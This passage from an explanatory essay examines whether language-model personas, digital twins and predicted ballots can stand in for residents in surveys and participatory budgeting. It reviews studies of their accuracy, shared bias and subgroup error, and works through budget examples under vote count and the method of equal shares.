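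A model that averages early and late answers would miss this. But always trusting the latest answer is risky too. Many of the steadier participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer factors as the sessions went on, and Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them or may just have been tired. Choices alone cannot show which, so they suggest also asking people for their reasons. A public body following this advice would go back to its voters from time to time, show them where their answers conflict, and let them say which ones they stand by. This would take up some of the time that virtual voters were supposed to save.

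### No way to answer "neither"

Even a voter whose answers are perfectly consistent can only choose among the options offered. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this objection in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, using San Francisco's public schools as their example. From 2011, families there ranked the schools they wanted from among 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm assigned children to satisfy those rankings as far as places allowed. Like virtual democracy, the system assumed that a ranking of the available options captures what people want, although it used no learned models or pairwise comparisons.

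Many families could not express what they wanted by ranking existing schools. A council of African American parents, for example, called for good programmes in low-income neighbourhoods, so that children would not have to leave their communities for a decent school. Parents without a car or a school bus could hardly rank a distant school first, however good it was. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools, and most of them got their first choice, but many still ended up in under-served schools. Even if every child in the city had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

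Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have roughly equal power and resources, and cite the food charity's project as an example. They propose that families state how much they care about factors such as distance or language programmes, have a say in the system's settings, and discuss what the district's goals should be. The food project did some of this. Its factors came from earlier interviews with stakeholders, and participants decided how much voting power each group had.

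Another partial remedy is to let people approve as many options as they like. Shah and colleagues' delegates approve every option whose utility passes a personal threshold, so a voter who finds every option too poor can approve none. A city that saw many empty ballots would know that its list was bad, but not what to add. Language models that answer for residents can respond to a proposal without a fixed list of factors, but someone still has to think of the proposal.

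The objection matters more when people dispute the options themselves. A van full of bread has to be delivered that afternoon, so little is lost by making people choose between two pantries. But if a parent wants a better school at the end of her street and that isn't an option, asking her to make more comparisons between the listed schools would not reveal what she wants.

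## Language models that answer in residents' place

A language model can read a proposal in ordinary words and answer a question about it, even if nobody had thought of the proposal when developers trained the model. It doesn't need a list of factors like the one the food charity's virtual voters used. A synthetic respondent is a language model instructed to answer a survey question as a particular person or kind of person would. A council could ask ten thousand synthetic respondents about its bus lane without contacting any residents.

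### What the model knows about the person

The simplest synthetic respondent is a persona, a short description that often contains only demographics. It might describe a 34-year-old woman who rents, has a degree and leans left. The model receives this description, then the question and the possible answers.

A digital twin draws on much more information about one real person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and economic choices. Answering them all took people almost two and a half hours.

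In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used interviews as well as survey answers. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of 1,052 American adults about their lives and views on society. The researchers put the transcripts, about 6,500 words each, into the model's instructions. The study first appeared in 2024, but its current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

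A transcript helps the model in two ways. Sometimes the person has already given the answer while talking about something else, as with about one in ten of the survey questions in Park and colleagues' test. For about four in ten, the transcript contains evidence the model can reason from. For example, a woman who mentions that she is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining questions, the model relies mostly on what it has learned about people in general.

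Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means adjusting its parameters using examples of how people answered. In the Brazilian study by Gudiño-Rosero and two colleagues, each example described a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, followed by two policy proposals and the one the volunteer preferred. The researchers included every pair in both orders because language models tend to favour an option based on its position in the list.

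### From answers to a percentage

The method used to get answers from the model can greatly change the result. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of renters favour the bus lane. If the council asks for each renter persona's single most likely answer, support among renters will come out at 100%. If the model instead states a probability, or draws its answers at random with that probability, support will come out at about 60%.

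The council then weights the answers so that the mix of personas matches the city. If 40% of residents rent and 60% own, and the model predicts 60% support among renters and 45% among owners, predicted support citywide is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51%. Equal numbers of renter and owner personas, unweighted, would have given 52.5%.

Weights correct the mix of people but not errors in the answers. If only 35% of owners really want the lane, actual support is 45%, and the council will wrongly believe it has a majority, even if it has counted its renters carefully.

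### Predicting one person's answer

Park and colleagues tested their synthetic respondents on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions. They withheld the test questions from the model and removed any that overlapped substantively with the interview. They also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later.

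| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks earlier | 79.5% |

Demographic personas did little better than giving everybody the most common answer. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic personas and people's own consistency, which is the best result in favour of the method. A full two-hour interview may not be necessary, since the interview alone still gave 67.1% with a random 80% of each transcript removed.

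But the extra information did not help the model predict what people would do when money was at stake. In five games where participants could keep, share or invest real money, the most detailed twins' predictions were off by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.27 for demographic personas and would have been 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. A council might therefore learn something from such twins about residents' opinion of a congestion charge, but much less about whether residents would pay it or take the bus.

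Peng and colleagues got far weaker results. They invited people who had answered the 500 questions back for 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes in all, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Many answers were on scales, so the researchers measured how close each prediction came:

accuracy = 1 − distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale

If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. By this measure, the twins scored 0.748, demographic personas 0.746, and a model given no information about the person 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore added almost no accuracy beyond what demographics provided.

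The twins were somewhat better than demographic personas at telling people apart. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people's own answers, against 0.15 for the personas. Correlation can improve without accuracy improving. If two neighbours answer 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is off by one point each time, and so is predicting 3 and 5, but only the second prediction shows which neighbour gave the higher answer. A correlation of 0.20 is still low, and the correlation on political questions was below that average.

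The two studies differ in several ways, so it is hard to say why their results are so far apart. They use different measures, and Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model. I suspect the questions matter most.

Interviews about people's lives and views are closely related to a survey about politics, religion and family, but a personality test has little to do with how someone rates a job advert written by an algorithm.

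In the Brazilian study, the best model correctly predicted 76.7% of choices between two proposals, compared with 50% for guessing. Gudiño-Rosero compared the models with a rule predicting that people always pick the proposals of the presidential candidate on their side of politics. The rule was right 71% of the time when left-wing volunteers chose a proposal from Lula's programme, and the best model did 15 points better. The models also got between 65% and 77% right when both proposals came from the same candidate, so party loyalty alone can't explain their accuracy.

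The models may have learned partly which proposals were popular with everyone. They trained on the choices of half of the 267 volunteers and predicted those of the other half, but both halves chose from the same 67 proposals. A simple count of which proposals usually win might also have done well. The test therefore gives little idea of how the models would handle a proposal that nobody had yet judged. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some changed their prediction when the two proposals swapped places.

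### Ten thousand personas with the same bias

A council that only wants to know how many residents favour the lane can live with many wrong predictions about individuals, provided they cancel out. Random errors do this as the number of respondents grows. An error that all the respondents share does not. If b is the shared bias, s the typical size of one respondent's random error and n the number of respondents, the typical error of the average is

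√(b² + s²/n)

On a yes-or-no question that splits a city evenly, s is about 50 percentage points. The table compares an unbiased method with one that overstates support by six points.

| Respondents | Typical error, no bias | Typical error, six-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 400 | 2.5 points | 6.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0 points |

The error in the last column never falls below six points, however many synthetic respondents the council adds. A random sample of about 70 real residents would give an error of about six points if all of them answered.

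Synthetic respondents are especially prone to shared bias because one model usually answers for all of them. The survey company Verasight concludes in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that synthetic samples are predictions of public opinion, not measurements of it, and are only as accurate as the underlying model. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the people's by 0.35 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). They calculate that asking about ten people would have been roughly as accurate. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations for the most detailed twins in Park and colleagues' study, which the same rough calculation equates to asking about 40 people.

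Some of these biases could mislead a public body. Peng and colleagues' twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, more accepting of hiring by algorithm and less bothered by targeted advertising. If a council asked such twins whether residents would mind a computer program dividing the road budget, the answers would probably overstate residents' acceptance.

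The Brazilian study is more favourable to the method at this level. Gudiño-Rosero took a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, and used their choices to estimate how often each proposal would win among all 267. The estimates accounted for about 30% of the variation in the proposals' actual win rates. Adding the models' predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only seven to ten percentage points. Predictions are most useful when there are very few direct answers, since even a biased model may provide more information than 13 people's answers. The volunteers were not a random sample of Brazilians, so these figures show only how well the method recovers that group's views.

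### Senate races nobody had seen

Most tests compare synthetic respondents with past surveys or elections, and the results may have been in the model's training data. In an often-cited 2023 study, language model personas matched 90% of the votes Americans reported, but those votes were from past elections.

The American midterms of November 2026 gave researchers results that could not have been in any model's training data. For *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states and asked GPT-6, one of OpenAI's newest models, how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. It drew the personas from a table of 21 million combinations of traits to match each state's population. It froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with that day's polling averages.

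| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, out of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The synthetic forecasts did worse than the polls, though not disastrously. Much of their disadvantage came from the shared lean. Removing it from both rows of errors leaves about √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the synthetic respondents and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 for the polls. One possible cause of the lean is that Verasight matched its personas to the 2024 election results, although it also used 2026 figures on party identification.

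Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result. It could not influence the election returns or change its forecasts afterwards, but another company might have built better personas. Fourteen races on one day are also weaker evidence than fourteen independent races, because a national swing affects them all.

Surveys of real people went wrong in the same direction. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that polls in the last three weeks of the campaign had Democrats about nine points ahead in the national vote for the House of Representatives, but they were on course to win it by about 14. Morris, who also co-wrote Verasight's test, thinks that most pollsters reached the right people but guessed wrong about which of them would vote. That guess is an inference too, so even an ordinary election poll relies partly on prediction.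 *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compares five polling organisations' final surveys of close Senate races and finds that their average error on the margin ranged from 2.1 to 7.2 points. Every miss of more than five points understated the Democrats.

Elections should be about the easiest case for synthetic respondents, because party loyalty predicts most votes and past results show roughly where each state stands. GPT-6 erred most with young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, the groups with the weakest party ties. With a bus lane, a model can't use party loyalty or past results to predict residents' views.

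### Groups that come out too similar or too different

Subgroup error is the gap between the predicted and actual result for one part of the population, such as renters or people over 65. It can be large even when the citywide figure is exactly right. Suppose half of a city rents and half owns, and 70% of renters and 50% of owners favour the lane, so overall support is 60%. If a model predicts 60% for both groups, the total is right, but the council won't see the 20-point difference between them. If it predicts 90% for renters and 30% for owners, the total is still right, but the council will expect a 60-point difference.

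Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared synthetic responses from three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. Depending on the topic, the models understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely showed which groups differed most. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. A council with one decent citywide survey would therefore have estimated each group's views better by using that average than by asking these models.

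The Pew Research Center tested digital twins in September 2026. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that they tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to show some opinions as nearly universal.

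When a model gives the most typical answer for each kind of person, opinions can look universal, as with the renters who all favoured the lane. This also exaggerates differences between groups. If 60% of renters and 45% of owners are in favour, every simulated renter says yes and every simulated owner says no, so a 15-point difference becomes a 100-point one. Asking for probabilities avoids this, but the probabilities can be too close to the model's estimate of opinion in general. When Verasight asked for probabilities in the midterm test, the personas mostly got the direction of differences between groups right but understated their size.

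Variety also shrinks within groups. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes. Bisbee and colleagues, in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* (2024), had already found that ChatGPT's answers were close on average to those of a large American election survey but varied too little. Small changes in wording altered the results, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months, so a council decision based on such figures would be hard to defend.

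Ratto found the models less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models also erased differences between groups in access to services, which are often what a city most needs to know. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for richer and better-educated people, and all six Brazilian models predicted graduates' choices better than other people's. Some of the people the models predict less accurately also live in the neighbourhoods that report fewer problems to 311, so a city that used synthetic respondents to fill the gaps in its complaint data could miss these residents in both.

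Richer information seems to reduce this unfairness. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic personas and 2.7 with the interview and survey. The smaller gap was below the 3.5-point gap in how consistently the groups answered when asked twice. The spread of predicted answers also rose, from 70% to 87% of the spread in real answers.

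Some large subgroup errors come from the survey of real people used to check the model, because it includes few members of the smallest groups. If it includes only 25 people from a group, its figure for that group will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance alone.

### New questions and newer models

A model's answer to a familiar question can come partly from its training data. Verasight found that the strongest synthetic respondents it could build recovered the overall split of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed in systematic ways on almost everything else.

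Peng and colleagues saw something similar with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment that many textbooks describe, but none in a new experiment on the same effect. They therefore seem to have reproduced the published finding in the classic experiment.

Local decisions are likely to be harder still. A model's training data includes a great deal about what Americans think of their president, but probably nothing about the clinic whose patients need the parking bays on a particular road. A council can describe the clinic in the prompt only if it already knows that the clinic matters.

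So far there is little evidence that better models will solve these problems. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no improvement over GPT-4.1. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, GPT-5 reasoned step by step and was given each person's actual voting record and one of their real opinions. It still did not consistently reproduce real survey results, and the extra information sometimes made its answers worse. Ratto's results, from December 2026, also come from leading models.

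Park and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews and survey answers better than GPT-4o, an older model, to bring average answers closer to the real ones. But when Opus 5.5 had only demographics, it hardly did better than guessing the most common answer. A more capable model can learn more from what a person has said, but it cannot recover what a short description leaves out, such as whether a particular renter cycles to work.

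### Correcting predictions with real answers

A council can measure a model's bias by putting the question to some residents directly. Suppose the model predicts an answer for each of 10,000 residents, and the council then asks 400 of them, chosen at random. It compares each person's actual answer with the predicted one and applies the average difference to everybody:

estimate = mean prediction for everyone + mean (actual − predicted) among those asked

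Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. Suppose the model predicts that 62% of the 10,000 residents favour the lane. Among the 400, it predicted 61%, but 52% are in favour. The model overstated support by nine points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%. Gudiño-Rosero also combined predictions with direct answers, but he added the predicted choices to the sample without subtracting a measured error.

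The same sum can be written as 52 + (62 − 61) = 53, which makes the model's contribution easier to see. The estimate is what the 400 people said, plus one point because the model's predictions suggest that they were slightly less keen on the lane than the city as a whole.

Whether that adjustment is worth having depends on individual accuracy. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, is roughly

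√(share of people the model gets wrong ÷ number of people asked)

If the model is wrong about 25% of people, the standard error is √(0.25/400), or 2.5 percentage points. The 400 answers alone have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48/400), which is also 2.5 points, so the predictions have gained the council nothing. If the model is wrong about only 10%, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the council would have had to ask about 1,000 people to do as well without it. (The formula ignores the nine-point average gap, which makes the true figures slightly lower.)

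With a standard error of 2.5 points, actual support could plausibly be between 48% and 58%. With an error of 1.6 points, the range is about 50% to 56%, which makes a majority much more likely. The best Brazilian model got 23% of choices between two proposals wrong, so it would have barely helped on a question like this one.

With a mediocre model, the council can get a slightly more precise estimate by adding only half of the one-point adjustment, which gives 52.5%. If the model is wrong about 25% of people, the standard error is then about 2.2 points, the same as from asking about 540 residents directly. On a lopsided question, a model has to be more accurate to be useful. If 90% of residents want a broken playground repaired, 400 direct answers have a standard error of 1.5 points, and adding the full adjustment from a model that is wrong about 10% of people doesn't reduce that error.

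The correction works only if the 400 are a random sample and they reply. If people who dislike the lane are more likely to answer, the correction will push the council's estimate toward their view. The council must also keep the 400 answers out of the model's training data, because a model that has already seen them will look more accurate than it is. The correction works much better for the citywide figure than for small groups. If 40 of the 400 live in one district and the model is wrong about a quarter of them, the standard error for that district is about eight percentage points.

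A model that is wrong about only one person in ten would probably need a lot of information about each resident. Park and colleagues paid their participants $60 each for the two-hour interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, paying 10,000 residents would cost $600,000. The researchers suggest reserving such detailed data for simulations that will serve many purposes, and a city that consults its residents every month might find the expense worthwhile. For a single bus lane, it would be far cheaper to ask another 600 people whether they want it.

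## Participatory budgeting with real and predicted votes

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. A parent who wants a playground on her street can propose one, whereas San Francisco's families could only rank existing schools.

Participatory budgeting started in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989. *Evaluating the application of NLP tools in mainstream participatory budgeting processes* (2021) cites an estimate of more than 11,600 cases worldwide. Studies cited in *Generative AI as a catalyst for democratic Innovation* (2025) found that infant mortality and poverty fell further in Brazilian cities that adopted it than in comparable cities that did not, though governments willing to share control of a budget may also differ in other ways. The sums vary widely. Aziz and Shah (2020) report in *Participatory Budgeting* that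 Paris and Madrid were each spending at least $100 million a year this way. The Swiss town of Aarau had 50,000 francs.

### From an idea to a finished project

Aarau's 2023 process took nine months. Pournaras, who helped study the process, reports in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) that residents proposed more than 160 ideas and 33 of them reached the ballot. Each voter then divided ten points among at least three projects.

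Before any vote, someone has to estimate what each idea would cost, merge duplicates and drop what the city can't build. *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting* (Zambrano, Contet and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cambridge, Massachusetts, received over 1,300 proposals in one cycle and spent months cutting them to 20. It adds that in most cities committees do this work in private, without clear objectives and with little documentation. A resident whose idea is cut has stated what she wants but can't vote for it.

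After the vote, organisers count the ballots and fund the winning projects. The city then carries them out, or the residents who proposed them do.

### Four kinds of ballot

Cities use different ballot formats for participatory budgeting. Most of the examples below come from *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023). Boston's youth budget vote is described in *Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020).

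| Ballot | What the voter does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Picks up to a set number of projects | Rome (3), Montreal (5), Lyon (10) |
| Ranking | Picks a few projects and puts them in order | Kraków (3), Gdynia (5) |
| Points | Divides points among projects | Gdańsk (5), Aarau (10) |
| Within the budget ("knapsack") | Picks any projects that the budget can cover together | Boston (2016) |

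Suppose a voter badly wants a playground and would quite like a bench. An approval ballot counts the two equally. A ranking shows which she prefers, and points show roughly by how much. A within-budget ballot makes her think about cost, for example whether she would rather have one new playground for $100,000 or repairs to two old ones for $50,000 each.

Studies disagree about which format people like best. In *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World*, Fairstein, Benadè and Gal (2023) had about 1,800 online participants vote in an imaginary city, each using one of six formats. Those who approved a fixed number of projects learned and finished the task fastest. They also rated their format highest for capturing what they wanted, although it records less than a ranking does. Ranking projects by value for money was the slowest and hardest format. *The (Computational) Social Choice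 Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that approval's lead over the other formats was not large.

Yang and Hausladen's team instead had 180 Zurich students try six ballot formats in a row on the same 24 projects. The students found approval and ranking easiest, but thought that ranking five projects or distributing ten points captured their preferences better. They clearly favoured ranking five projects as the format a city should use. The difference between the studies probably comes partly from their designs, since someone who has only seen an approval ballot has no ranking to compare it with. Students may also tolerate more complicated ballots than other residents would.

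Neither experiment spent real money. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (Gelauff and Goel, 2024) uses ballots from 124 real votes on a Stanford University platform, mostly in North America. People took longer to complete more complex ballots but were no more likely to abandon them. In 17 votes, some people filled in both an approval ballot and a within-budget one. In 16 of these, most voters chose projects with a higher average cost on the approval ballot. The average difference was about 4% of the whole budget. But the most expensive project each person chose hardly changed. Voters seem to choose their costly favourites first and then, on a within-budget ballot, look for something cheap that still fits.

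### Who votes

In Aarau, 1,703 of 14,310 eligible residents (12%) voted. Immigrants and teenagers could take part, and the town had earlier sent every citizen a letter inviting them to a survey. Turnout in big cities is usually much lower. Toulouse, a city of about half a million people, had 7,260 voters in 2024, up from 4,532 in 2022. Warsaw, with about 1.9 million residents, had 75,255 voters in 2024, down from 95,899 in 2021. Fairstein and colleagues cite older turnout rates of 1% to 3% in Chicago and as little as 0.1% in Germany.

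A budget vote can reach more people than a council meeting. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) estimates that about one in 1,000 registered voters in the United States takes part in a local council meeting in a given year. White people's share of participants was 16 percentage points higher than their share of registered voters.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) reports that Aarau's voters were balanced by gender and citizenship and came from all 18 districts. That doesn't show that they wanted the same things as the 88% who didn't vote. Gelauff and Goel warn that who votes depends heavily on how a city recruits voters, so other cities can't assume even this demographic balance.

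### Ten voters and a budget of 100

Suppose ten voters share a budget of 100 and have approved these projects:

| Project | Cost | Actual supporters | Supporters a model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | Voters 1–6 | Voters 1–8 |
| B | 50 | Voters 1–5 | Voters 1–5, 7 and 8 |
| C | 40 | Voters 7–10 | Voters 9 and 10 |

Most cities fund the project with the most votes first, then work down the list, skipping any project they can no longer afford. On the actual votes, A comes first with six and B second with five. Funding both uses up the budget, and voters 7 to 10 get nothing.

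The method of equal shares gives each voter 10 to spend. A project wins only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares, and the method first funds the project with the lowest cost per supporter. A costs each of its six supporters 8.33, while B and C cost 10 per supporter, so A is funded first. B's five supporters now have only 1.67 each and can't afford it. Voters 7 to 10 still have 40 between them, which pays for C. A and C win, with 10 left over.

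Vote count funds A and B, which have 11 approvals in total, and equal shares funds A and C, which have 10. A city that only wants to satisfy the most approvals should choose A and B, but that leaves four voters without a project they approved, whereas A and C give every voter at least one.

The students in Zurich thought the outcome of equal shares was fairer. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (Rosenfeld and Talmon, 2021) reports a separate experiment that suggests caution about newer counting rules in general. Some of these rules met the expectations of its 215 participants poorly, and more standard rules met them better. Equal shares has been used in practice only since 2023, first in Aarau and the Polish towns of Wieliczka and Świecie.

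### The same budget with predicted votes

Suppose a model predicts the ten voters' ballots correctly, except that it has voters 7 and 8 approving A and B instead of C. The ballots contain 30 yes-or-no choices, one for each voter and project, and the model gets 24 of them right. Its individual accuracy is 80% overall, but 100% for the six voters in the majority and 50% for the four in the minority.

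Under equal shares, each of A's eight predicted supporters now pays 6.25 for it. The seven predicted supporters of B then have 26.25 left between them, and C's two remaining supporters have 20. Neither group can afford its project, so the method buys only A. If the city spends the remaining 50 by vote count, it buys B, leaving the minority's project, C, unfunded.

A much smaller error can have the same effect. If the model's only mistake is to miss that voter 7 wants C, it gets 29 of 30 approvals right. But C costs 40 and its other three supporters have only 30 to spend, so the rest of the money again goes to B by vote count.

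The result therefore depends on how the city spends leftover money. Aarau raised every voter's share by one unit at a time and repeated the count for as long as the winners fit the real budget. With the single error, C wins under this procedure, because its three supporters can afford it once each has 14, whereas B's supporters would need 19 each. With the original six errors, B wins, because its seven supposed supporters can afford it at 14 each, whereas C's two would need 20 each.

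Funding by vote count picks A and B with the actual votes and with both sets of predictions. The errors leave the result unchanged only because voters 7 to 10 had no effect on it to begin with.

### Personas fill in real ballots

How often language models make such mistakes depends on how well they can predict a whole ballot. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) had two 2023 models, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, vote in place of the 180 Zurich students. Each persona described a student's home district, their stated interest in nature, culture and transport, and how much they cared about a project's cost.

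The researchers measured how well each pair of ballots matched by dividing the number of projects on both by the number on either. Two ballots of five projects that share two score 2/8, or 0.25. GPT-4 averaged 0.30, so it typically got a little over two of a student's five projects right. Picking five of the 24 at random would get about one right.

The overall ranking was closer. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (every pair of projects is in the opposite order) to 1 (every pair is in the same order). GPT-4's personas reached 0.54, so about 77% of pairs were in the right order. But reversing the list of projects or their ID numbers changed the outcome, even though the models gave convincing reasons for individual votes.

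The votes of GPT-4's personas also followed their descriptions too closely. Real students gave only about half of their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category, while the personas gave more. A student from the north of the city who likes transport may still vote for a park in the south because other people need it.

Majumdar and colleagues ran a much larger test, with more than 50,000 personas in 363 elections. The researchers built all 363 from three American national elections and Aarau's budget process by varying the ballot format, the model, the description of the voter and the counting rule. Most of the personas voted in the American elections. Only 3,030, standing in for 505 people, filled in Aarau's real ballot. The six language models included GPT-3, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and the researchers collected their answers in 2023 and 2025.

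| Vote | Options | Average agreement between persona and voter |
|---|---|---|
| American national elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, survey before the vote | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, real ballot | 33 | 5.7% |

Agreement here means the share of a voter's pairwise preferences that the persona reproduced. Random guessing would give about 50% with two candidates and far less with 33 projects, so part of the drop reflects a harder task. Still, at 5.7% agreement, the personas evidently reflected very little of which projects their voters wanted. A conventional machine-learning model given the same personal details did slightly better than the language models.

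### Good winners from bad ballots

Although the personas' ballots were poor, they often produced the same winners as the real votes. Majumdar and colleagues report average agreement of 69.9% with the real outcome under two rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Phragmén's rule gives voters money gradually and buys a project as soon as its supporters can afford it. The average was 31.6% higher than under vote count, partly because equal shares funds more projects, and cheaper ones. When the researchers compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage was 22.8%.

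They think the results agreed because cheap projects need few supporters and so tend to win whichever residents vote. When they removed 80% of Aarau's voters, the method of equal shares still funded 84% of the original winners. If they are right, much of the agreement came from the projects' prices and the counting rule, and less from the models' information about Aarau's residents. Running randomly completed ballots through equal shares would show how much the personas added.

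The result is compatible with the ten-voter example, where one wrong prediction made project C lose. With predicted votes, equal shares can keep most winners and still drop a project whose supporters can only just afford it. To find out whether minorities lose projects this way, a city would have to check which projects lost funding because of the predictions, as well as how many.

Equal shares also worked well when real ballots were missing. Fairstein and colleagues found that using only 25% to 50% of the ballots in their experiment rarely changed which projects it funded, while vote count was highly sensitive to turnout. But they left out ballots at random, and people who don't vote in real elections aren't a random sample. Equal shares also funded nearly the same projects whichever ballot format people had used.

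### Replacing people who stay away

Majumdar and colleagues tested personas as replacements for three groups who might be especially likely to abstain: people with weak digital skills, those with little interest in politics and those who distrust institutions. They started with 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys before and after the vote. They removed the ballots of people in each group and put personas in their place. Then they measured how much of the resulting damage the personas repaired:

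recovery = (agreement with personas − agreement without them) ÷ (1 − agreement without them)

If the missing ballots reduce agreement with the full result to 80% and the personas raise it to 90%, recovery is 0.10/0.20, or 50%.

Of the 252 voters, 126 had little interest in politics. When GPT-3.5 personas replaced 94 of them under equal shares, recovery was up to 50% higher than when personas replaced voters picked at random. The improvement over random replacement was 40% for people with weak digital skills and 25% for those who distrusted institutions. Recovery averaged about 7% higher under equal shares and Phragmén's rule than under vote count.

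These percentages correspond to few projects. Under equal shares, replacing likely abstainers corrected an average of 0.71 more projects than replacing random voters did. Under vote count, the average difference was 0.47 projects.

The people replaced in this test had also all voted, which makes the test easier than predicting the votes of people who really abstained. They had answered detailed questions about which kinds of projects they liked, and leaving those answers out reduced agreement more than leaving out any other information. A city will have no such answers for someone who ignores both the survey and the vote. In Aarau, 3,592 people answered the survey before the vote, more than twice as many as voted, so the town did have information about some people who didn't vote. But if residents are willing to fill in a survey about parks and sports grounds, the town could include a ballot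 with it.

Majumdar and colleagues say they don't advocate AI substitutes for people who choose not to vote. A persona doesn't show whether a nonvoter forgot the deadline, found the website too difficult or wanted no part in the process.

### Choosing a budget without any votes

Damle and Faltings (2025), in *LLMs for Resource Allocation*, asked language models to choose the winning projects themselves. They used 24 small online votes, each with about 75 participants and 10 or 20 projects. In one version, the models saw everyone's votes. In another, they saw only the projects, the costs, the budget and details such as each participant's age, sex and education. The models were LLaMA-3.1-70B, Nvidia's adaptation of it, and Qwen2.5-72B, all from 2024.

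The researchers scored each choice by counting the approvals its funded projects had received and comparing that total with that of a simple procedure that picks projects by approvals per dollar.

| What the models saw | Score (simple procedure = 1) | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Votes as numbers | 0.67 | 80% |
| Votes described in words | 0.70 | 75% |
| No votes | 0.68 | 72% |

A valid answer had the right format and stayed within the budget. The models scored about as well without the votes as with them, and Damle and Faltings conclude that language models show promise where cities can't easily collect explicit preferences.

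The scores may instead reflect how badly the models used the votes. Given the votes, the simple procedure easily outscores them using only arithmetic. In one case, a model given the votes stopped after spending $137,000 of a $500,000 budget. When prompted to treat the task as an optimisation problem, Qwen scored 0.90 with the votes and 0.82 without them, so votes did help a model that could use them.

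The 24 votes also closely resemble the 24 groups in Fairstein and colleagues' experiment, which shared just four lists of projects. If they are the same, the test covers little variety. A budget can also have a high total when one group gets nothing. In the ten-voter example, A and B receive more approvals than A and C, so the budget that gives the minority nothing would score higher.

Zambrano and colleagues object that such tools might let a city run participatory budgeting without asking anyone to vote, which organisers and residents might find hard to accept.

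### Predicting which proposals will be popular

They propose a more limited use, in which a model helps organisers sort proposals and residents still choose the winners. They tested it on votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw, using GPT-4o mini (2024) and Mistral Large 3 (late 2025).

Asking the models to pick the most popular projects worked little better than chance. The researchers then showed them the results of similar projects from the city's previous vote and asked them to estimate each project's votes separately. In Toulouse, this raised Kendall's τ for Mistral from 0.09 to 0.39, compared with 0.30 for the best conventional machine-learning model. Adding the projects' full descriptions raised it to 0.46, meaning that about 73% of pairs of projects were in the right order. In Warsaw, Mistral reached 0.56 for the 2023 vote, but it had already scored 0.50 without past results.

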